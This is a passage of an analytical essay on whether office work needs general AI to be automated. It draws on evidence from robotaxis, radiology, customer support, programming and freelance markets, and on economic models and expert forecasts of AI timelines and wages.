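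Waymo's service is still severely restricted. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for each city, which range from over 1,200 cars covering 860 square kilometres around San Francisco to a few dozen cars in the newest cities. Waymo then added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Its cars still serve less than a thousandth of the country's land, although a much larger share of Americans live in the areas they serve. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026.

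People still help driverless cars from a distance. If a car can't determine which lane to take, it can stop and send a request to a remote worker, who picks the lane or draws a path for it. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, thinks this makes driverless cars a little deceptive. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, quoted in the essay *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, he suggests that the person is still involved but companies have moved them out of sight.

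From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, according to figures the company must give state regulators, reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. If each stop takes a remote worker two minutes and the cars average 15 miles an hour, they drove for 2.2 million hours and needed about 5,400 hours of help, or roughly one hour for every 400 on the road. Waymo must employ more people than that implies, because somebody has to be free whenever a car needs help, but the remote workers are clearly not doing most of the driving.

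The cars detect exceptions and refer them to a person, on a very large scale. This works because they usually recognise when they are stuck and can safely stop and wait. A system preparing the analyst's sales report gets no such obvious warning. It can miss the invoice that a clerk booked twice and still finish the report.

Hubbard also notes that the cars needed help just as often per mile as in the previous quarter, so they may not be getting more independent, though three months is a short time to judge by. Their collision rate fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. That rate includes any contact, however minor, so it isn't directly comparable with accident statistics for human drivers, who don't report every scrape.

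Karpathy explains the long wait for driverless cars with his "march of nines". Around 2014 a friend gave him a ride in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. But in his experience, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team added two or three nines. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years.

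Running many cars makes rare cases easier to learn from. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted in the same essay, says the fleet encounters a once-in-a-lifetime event every week or every month. Assuming a person drives 800,000 miles in a lifetime, Waymo's cars in California now drive about 40 lifetimes' worth each quarter, so they would encounter such an event every two or three days. An office system used by thousands of firms could learn from rare cases in a similar way if the firms were willing to share them, but a system used by only one manufacturer couldn't.

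The essay, written when Waymo had about 2,000 cars, argues that the company would have deployed far more if it had solved self-driving. The fleet has since doubled, and Stumpf reports a plan to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The essay's other evidence is now more convincing. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2021, and General Motors closed its robotaxi service, Cruise, in December 2024, so even well-funded companies found the work too hard or too expensive.

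Driving a taxi around a city therefore doesn't need AGI, even though it involves situations nobody listed in advance. Waymo's specialised system manages with good sensors, detailed maps, a limited area and a little human help. No one yet knows whether a specialised system could drive anywhere a person can. Taxi driving is becoming automated one neighbourhood at a time.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. In effect, he was predicting that a highly skilled job did not need general intelligence.

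In a 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models that US regulators had cleared. Most detect one thing, such as a stroke or a lump in the lung. Some save a lot of work. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women having breast scans, AI sorted the scans by risk so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers.

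Demand for radiologists has nevertheless grown. According to Mousa, American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and average pay had risen 48% in ten years, to $520,000. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton made his forecast. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he was right about the direction but not the timing.

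Analysing images also took only 36% of radiologists' time in a study that Mousa cites. A tool that finds strokes has to work in hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in its training data, and many tools do noticeably worse there. Narrow tools could some day cover most of the findings on a scan between them, but nobody has combined them into a system that does a radiologist's whole job. Whether that job requires near-general AI therefore remains an open question, although many of its individual tasks do not.

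### Customer support

Call-centre work, which Ng used as an example for his AGI test, is more varied than its scripts, because customers describe the same fault in many different ways and some of them are angry. But companies keep records of millions of past conversations, which give AI far more to learn from than it has for most office jobs.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI in customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed about 5,000 support agents at a large software firm as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained roughly twice as much, while the best agents gained very little and the quality of their work fell slightly.

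The researchers think the assistant passed on what the best agents did, even though they might not have been able to explain it. This is evidence that AI can take over skills that nobody has written down. But a person still chose and sent every reply, so this doesn't show that the AI could do the job alone.

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models was handling two-thirds of its customer chats, the work of about 700 full-time agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but the assistant went on handling most of the chats.

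Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs because a new voice system was taking calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing, and within weeks the bank apologised and offered the workers their jobs back.

Rehiring does not necessarily mean that the technology failed, although headlines can make it sound that way. At Klarna, AI took over most of the conversations and left the awkward ones to people, so by number of cases the work was largely automated well before AGI. Nobody outside the company knows what share of working hours the automated conversations represented. The bank seems to have misjudged the amount of work as much as what the system could do.

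### Software engineering

Yampolskiy and Latent Space both listed programming among the work that might need AGI. General-purpose models can now do a lot of it, but it is less clear how much they help people who already know the code.

METR ran a careful early test in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that most of them had contributed to for years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They spent time writing prompts, waiting, and repairing code that was nearly right, and they knew many things about their projects that the AI couldn't look up because they weren't written down.

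METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and others held back the tasks they thought AI would help with most, so the true gain was probably larger. All of this work predates the models that lead the tests in late 2026.

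AI companies more often report how much of their code AI writes. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Amodei said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on many teams at Anthropic.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of an engineer's job it does. An engineer may spend a morning finding out what a customer needs, then describe it in three sentences and have Claude write all 2,000 lines of code.

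Karpathy expects software to have its own march of nines wherever mistakes are serious. A bug in a weekend project hardly matters, but a security hole in a company's main product could expose the personal details of millions of people. So AI could be good enough for one kind of programming years before another, even when the two look equally difficult.

Programming fits part of what the necessity reading predicts, because the systems that do it best are general-purpose models, not specialised code writers. But those models could write useful programs long before they could run a small experiment at Epoch AI without botching it. So even if programming needs broad ability, it doesn't need all the abilities that office work does.

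### What freelancers' clients did

A client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs, so changes should show up in freelance markets sooner than in offices. Freelance projects are also much like those in the Remote Labor Index, most of which came from the marketplace Upwork.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work. Clients asked for new combinations of skills, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work, but other figures also suggest that clients are changing what they buy, not just buying less.

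Siddiq (2026) and co-author Niuniu Zhang at UCLA studied 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A freelancer's education, experience and ratings became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have decided that the difference between a good freelancer and an average one mattered less if both could use AI.

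The fall looks steeper in counts of new job postings. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports figures from the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (32%), IT and networking (27%), and translation (20%). These counts don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of a weak market or of clients moving to other sites.

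Entry-level postings fell the most, dropping 29.3% in the first half of 2026, from 106,485 to 75,268, while the whole market shrank by 19.1%. Most of that drop matched the general decline, but the entry-level share of all postings also fell by about an eighth. Upwork's managers said AI was cutting into contracts worth $500 or less. On Fiverr, a rival site, the number of active buyers fell by 21.9% in a year, but the number of clients who completed projects worth $1,000 or more rose by 13%.

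This pattern fits the idea that AI can do some kinds of work at entry level but not at expert level. Clients can now make a simple poster themselves, but they still hire a person to be responsible for a whole marketing campaign. Price complicates this explanation, since clients may accept a worse poster if it is free.

Some of the new work is repairing what AI produced. Huxiu reports that Upwork jobs of this kind grew by 70% in a year. In software they were 8.3 times as common as in 2023, and in design 7.9 times. A client who once paid an illustrator for an entire children's book may now generate the pictures and pay someone to make the characters look the same on every page. That is the part of the illustrator's job still left to a person, and better models may soon do it too.

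### What employers report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In the US, 78% of firms used AI, compared with an average of 69% across all four countries. But more than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected how many people their firms employed over the previous three years, and the average effect was essentially zero.

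A firm can count as using AI in such a survey even if it uses very little. The list of qualifying uses included robotics and making images, and only 41% of firms used language models to write text. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week. They expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting jobs by 0.7%. About two-thirds of the British cuts were to come from hiring fewer people, so current staff might hardly notice them.

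The averages can also hide large changes at individual firms. Executives chose from five answers, and the most negative was a cut of more than 5%, which the researchers counted as 7.5%. A firm that had replaced half its staff would be recorded as having cut 7.5%. Firms that AI had put out of business wouldn't be included.

A second survey, of nearly 750 executives, had broadly similar results. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment, but routine clerical jobs were declining and demand for skilled technical staff was rising. Yotzov and colleagues also cite an American study of payroll records, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. A Danish study found that AI had had almost no effect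 on anyone's pay or hours by 2024.

Workers' own accounts can undercount jobs lost to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll in which about 3% of American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and 6% said they had moved into a role that AI created. The poll covered only people who were employed at the time, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not yet found another.

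### Why employment is a poor guide to capability

An employer may keep a person in a job for years after a machine can do it, so these surveys don't show that AI can't yet do much knowledge work.

Adoption takes time because a firm has to hear that a system works, connect it to its records, test it, and decide what to do with the staff. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey were describing three years that began when the best models could barely finish a short coding task. The survey ended in January, months before AI could do even a sixth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it could not have measured the effects of the late-2026 models.

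Demand can also grow as work gets cheaper. Suppose radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images and AI takes over half of that. Each radiologist then saves 18% of her time and can handle about 22% more patients. If the number of scans grows by 4% a year, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before within about five years, and no one could tell from employment alone that AI was doing half of the reading.

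Sometimes a job survives for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want to deal with a person and institutions may need a person they can hold accountable. A court may insist on a certified translator, and a hospital's insurer may refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. Waymo needed permission from California regulators before it could carry passengers in San Diego and Sacramento, however well its cars drove.

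Falling employment is also weak evidence that AI has reached human level. A company might cut its support staff because interest rates have risen and then attribute the cuts to AI, or it might replace them with something worse and cheaper, as Klarna's chief executive more or less admitted his company had done.

To find out when AI became able to do a job, researchers need records of the work, including who did each part, how often a person had to step in and how serious the mistakes were. California collects much of this information about driverless taxis and publishes it every quarter, but no government requires similar records of how sales reports are prepared.

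## What the claim implies for forecasts

Two forecasters can agree that AI will be able to do all office work by 2034 and still disagree about how much it will be able to do in 2032. One thinks that tasks become automatable at a steady rate, so she expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2032. The other thinks that much knowledge work is AGI-complete in the timing sense. He expects that in 2032 AI will help nearly every office worker but be able to replace few of them, and that within a year or two after that it will be able to replace most of them.

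His forecast is harder to check in advance. If AI has fully automated little work by 2031, that would fit both his forecast and a forecast of AGI in 2060.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) quantifies this disagreement by asking how much more *effective compute* developers would need to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that could readily do 20% of them. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably put the AI to work on the task within a year if it made that a priority. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so better algorithms increase it just as more chips do.

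He measures the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The length of the transition is then roughly

years = gap (orders of magnitude) ÷ growth (orders of magnitude per year).

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to cross, and a gap of one takes one year.

In this framework, the AGI-complete claim can take two forms. Either the gap is small, so that AI able to do a fifth of the work is close to being able to do all of it, or the gap is large but most tasks lie at its far end. The table compares both forms with an even spread of tasks. Effective compute grows tenfold a year in every row, and the percentages in the middle row are invented.

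| Share of cognitive work AI could do | 4 years before | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | AI can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of four, tasks spread evenly | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Gap of four, most tasks at the far end | 20% | 22% | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Gap of one | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20% | 100% |

In the lower two rows, at least 70% of the work becomes automatable in the final year, but people get less warning in the bottom row. In the middle row, firms and governments have four years to learn from AI that can do a fifth of the work, compared with one year in the bottom row.

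Davidson's best guess is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence is loose and gives different estimates. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain size with IQ in people suggests about two. If AI can learn a fifth of tasks from examples that take seconds but has to practise on month-long projects to learn the rest, the gap is more than five.

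He also considers how awkward it is to automate part of a job. A firm that hands a fifth of an analyst's work to AI has to rearrange the other four-fifths around it. If that costs too much, the firm will wait until AI can do nearly the whole job. The first AI that could readily do 20% of tasks would then be only slightly less capable than one that could do them all. This is a good argument that the gap is small, even if office work doesn't need general intelligence. But some employers hand over pieces of jobs, as Epoch AI has with its basic charts.

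To estimate how fast developers will cross the gap, Davidson first assumes that AI doesn't help with AI research. Effective compute then grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing takes eight years. A more careful version with extra bottlenecks gives 12 years, or five if AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms. When he runs the model many times with different plausible inputs, the median is about three years, and 80% of the results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

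The AGI-complete claim affects how fast AI progresses as well as how far it has to go. AI can cut the time needed from 12 years to five only if it can do much of the work of AI research before it can do everything else. If AI research is itself AGI-complete, most of that help comes too late to save much time.

Davidson counts any part of a person's workflow as a task if the brain does it or someone could do it remotely. Noticing that nobody has looked at warehouse costs would count, for example. AI that could do 100% of tasks could therefore do every office job, but if AI could do 50% of tasks, his framework doesn't show how many whole jobs it could do. He also allows the AI that could do 100% of tasks to be many narrow systems working together, and thinks his model fits this interpretation better than one in which the AI is a single general system. A small gap would therefore support the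 timing reading but not the necessity reading.

Davidson's forecast depends on the assumption that enough compute would produce AGI and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. It leaves out training data and practice environments. If developers have to collect these separately for law, accounting and sales analysis, they will probably start with the largest markets, and no single gap will describe the transition. The forecast could also be wrong if a necessary discovery is missing. For example, if office work requires continual learning, more compute might not help until somebody works out how to build it.

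### Whether the tasks run out

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how automation would affect wages. They divide all human work into tiny "atomistic" tasks and rank these by complexity, which they would measure by the computation a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

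The forecast for wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. In the unbounded case, where they don't, machines might take over 5% of the remaining tasks each year. People would still have 60% of the tasks to themselves after ten years and about 8% after 50 years, and their share would never reach zero. If enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. In the bounded case, machines might take over 5% of the *original* tasks each year and finish in 20 years. Wages then collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing power, which is a reason to expect a maximum.

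Wages can also fall before machines can do everything. The following example uses their equations with a fixed stock of machines that can do three times as much work as the workforce. It assumes that extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 |
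| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

At 50%, people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, and their work is scarce and well paid. At 75%, so many people compete for so few tasks that human work is no longer scarcer than machine work, and a worker earns only what a machine with the same output would. Wages are back where they started, although the economy produces four times as much. If investors build more machines, human work becomes scarce again and wages recover. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

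If much knowledge work is AGI-complete, many tasks are bunched just below the maximum complexity. Office workers would spend a long time in the upper rows of the table, with rising pay, and then move quickly through the lower rows. Korinek and Suh also simulate nearly the opposite case, in which AI automates many cognitive jobs early but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. In that simulation, wages collapse and then recover.

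Atomistic tasks are much smaller than the tasks on O*NET's lists. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. An AI can do an ordinary task from start to finish only if it can do every atomistic task in it, so steady progress on the small tasks can produce a sudden rise in the number of larger tasks it can complete, as with the requirements on Epoch AI's marking schemes. This could explain bunching without appealing to general intelligence.

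The model would be misleading if computation isn't what makes office work hard to automate. Acting on the sales director's request in March to show returns separately takes almost no computation, but the AI has to know about the request. People may also insist on keeping some jobs human, such as priest or judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

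### Pay after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies the long run after AGI arrives. It assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. To keep growing, the economy needs more *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, but not more *supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality, design and customer support. These labels don't depend on how hard the work is for AI, which already handles most customer chats at some companies.

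In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Nobody can earn more than the value of the compute that would replace them, so if replacing the analyst takes compute worth $40 an hour, no employer will pay her $50 an hour.

A worker's pay needn't fall to zero, but it stops growing with the economy. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. When the economy also has 100 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. When it has 900 units they receive 10%, and when it has 9,900 they receive 1%, even if each worker earns as much as before. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than they were before AGI.

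His results don't depend on the order in which AI learned to do the work, so they aren't evidence for or against the AGI-complete claim. They do show why a person might keep a job that AI can do. If the analyst's report needs a near-general system, that system may at first cost more to run than it costs to employ her.

Restrepo's prediction that workers' share of income falls to zero fails if people remain essential to even one kind of bottleneck work. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) supposes that production depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and that machines can never do some of the essential physical work. Workers then keep half of all income permanently. If machines can eventually do that work, but only at a very high cost, automating it may still take a long time. In Bara's numerical example, cognitive work becomes automatable after about 11.5 years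 and physical work after 92. The same reasoning would protect office workers if an essential office task were impossible to automate, but Bara gives no reason to expect that.

### Work that nobody can afford to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider the argument over whether a system counts as AGI a distraction. They focus on the cost of having AI do a piece of work and the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of doing the work falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying it falls slowly, if at all, because verification takes human time and expertise.

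They sort work into four zones. The examples here are only illustrations.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": matching invoices with orders | "Runaway risk": searching a company's accounts for fraud |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan": writing down a recorded tune, for the models of mid-2026 | "Pure tacit": deciding the scope of an audit |

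If AI can draft an estate plan for $50 and a lawyer charges $1,000 to check it properly, making the AI ten times cheaper lowers the total only from $1,050 to $1,005. The client can save much more by skipping the check, and Catalini and colleagues worry that many firms will skip it.

Forecasters can mistake work that is hard to verify for AGI-complete work. A firm may keep its estate lawyers for years after AI can write equally good estate plans, because nobody can tell how good the plans are. Or it may dismiss the lawyers while AI's plans are still worse than theirs.

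Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become harder over time. People learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it, so if AI takes over entry-level jobs, there will be fewer experts later.

Their conclusions would change if AI could check AI reliably. They doubt it can, because the AI checking the work may miss the same errors as the AI that did it, as happened when the AI grader overrated designs in the Remote Labor Index tests. Mathematics is an exception, since a simple program can verify a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read. No such program exists for estate plans, but better records of how past plans turned out would make them easier to check.

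### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

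That is a gap of 69 years between two events that sound almost identical. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

A machine that is better than people at every task is also better at coordinating with colleagues and deciding what needs doing. It is hard to see what would then keep people in their jobs for another 69 years, especially since both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. So the gap between the two answers may not mean that researchers think a job is much more than its tasks.

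Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possible causes. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned "occupations", or thought about adoption despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also confuses the occupation date with adoption, describing it as one that requires economic deployment.

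Smaller changes in wording also moved the answers a lot. Researchers asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Those asked instead for probabilities at fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The survey is therefore poor evidence about whether being able to do all of a job's tasks amounts to being able to do the job.

Its dates are also outdated. The researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. Their date for automating every occupation may not be equally wrong, because proving a theorem is a much better-defined task than doing an accountant's job.

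*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a more recent survey that tried to cover tasks and occupations in one question. AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, answered it in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

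This definition is stricter than the AGI-complete claim needs, because AI could match the median accountant long before it outperforms nine in ten. It is also too loose, because an AI could meet it and still be unable to do a tenth of the tasks in every job. If the rest of each job depended on those tasks, every firm would still need people.

The same panel has been too cautious about at least one short-term milestone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one batch of the problems soon after the survey closed. Panellists may also be too cautious about office work, but a programming score is weak evidence of that.

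### Dates for particular tasks

Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave separate dates for the three tasks from his own job that AI failed in February 2026.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to a website and newsletter | 10% | Mid-2028 |

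Ho bases the website's date partly on METR's time horizons, but he could find no similar trend for writing. He thinks AI companies have less reason to work on writing. The US has about 1.7 million software engineers, whose median pay is $133,000, and about 350,000 writers, whose median pay is around $70,000. Multiplying the figures gives a rough wage bill of $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing, so the software market is about nine times as large.

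The three dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but this is weak support for the timing reading. Ho chose all three tasks because he thought they would be hard for AI, and a wider selection would probably have more spread-out dates.

Ho rejects the idea that doing the tasks means doing the job. He expects AI to take over large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, while he moves on to managing AI systems, working around their odd weaknesses, and thinking about what to study. He expects his job to last a few years after that. He thinks people who equate a job with one important task tend to predict the job's automation too early, because they discover the next obstacle only when AI has removed the last one.

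### Suleyman's 18 months

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying of computer work, such as a lawyer's or an accountant's, that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means by some time between February and August 2027.

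Fortune's headline turned Suleyman's forecast into one about "all white-collar work", but he had said "most of those tasks". AI could do most of an accountant's tasks while every firm still employed an accountant. His phrase "fully automated" also leaves it unclear whether he meant what AI will be able to do or what employers will use it for.

Whether he turns out to be right also depends on what counts as a task. Two months after he spoke, GPT-5.5 was already matching or beating professionals on most GDPval tasks, which come with complete briefs. But in November the best system still fell short on most whole freelance projects.

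Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, replies with evidence that AI had changed little so far. Lawyers and accountants were mostly trying it on narrow tasks such as reviewing documents, and higher profits were largely confined to technology companies. A consultancy attributed about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 to AI, a small share of the American workforce. This evidence counts against the view that the change has already happened, but much less against a forecast about 2027, particularly if many tasks are about to become automatable together. Suleyman does have a commercial interest in the forecast, since Microsoft sells AI to offices.

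### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has the most dramatic of these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. An AI company would choose such a system with no human researchers over the world's best human research team with no AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

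They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the model of the group member with the shortest timelines gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then extended several recent trends, most of which lead to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

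The definition of a superhuman AI researcher covers the whole job, since it requires that the company could do without its staff. But one of the trends is the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated to various degrees, so that calculation infers automation of the job from automation of tasks. The group knows this is a weak point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in August that it was unclear what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They had begun to rely more on how much AI speeds up the programmers' work, which at least includes the effect of whatever AI still can't do.

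The step from automating AI research to automating all white-collar work needs a separate argument. The group expects automated researchers to improve AI so quickly that every other office job could follow within months. Todd also thinks this sequence is possible, and it fits the timing reading. But if accountancy also requires years of firms' private records, a brilliant AI researcher may not be able to compensate for missing records that quickly.

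The forecast also depends heavily on one estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

### Those who expect it to take longer

Economists tend to expect much smaller changes. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a March 2026 study by Karger and co-authors, who asked economists what share of American adults would be in the labour force under different rates of AI progress. The share was 62.6% in 2025, and the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% if progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid.

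So even rapid progress would remove only about four more adults in every hundred from the labour force than slow progress. These economists don't seem to think that AI able to do most tasks will leave most people without jobs. They could be right about that and still be wrong about existing occupations, because an accountant who loses her job to AI and becomes a nurse is still in the labour force. They also expect clerical workers to be among the groups that lose the most jobs by 2030.

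Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts his view with that of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who then expected AGI around 2031. In the survey it analyses, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting AI's progress in 2025. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do people's jobs, so their accuracy on test scores is little help in deciding whose forecast about jobs to trust.
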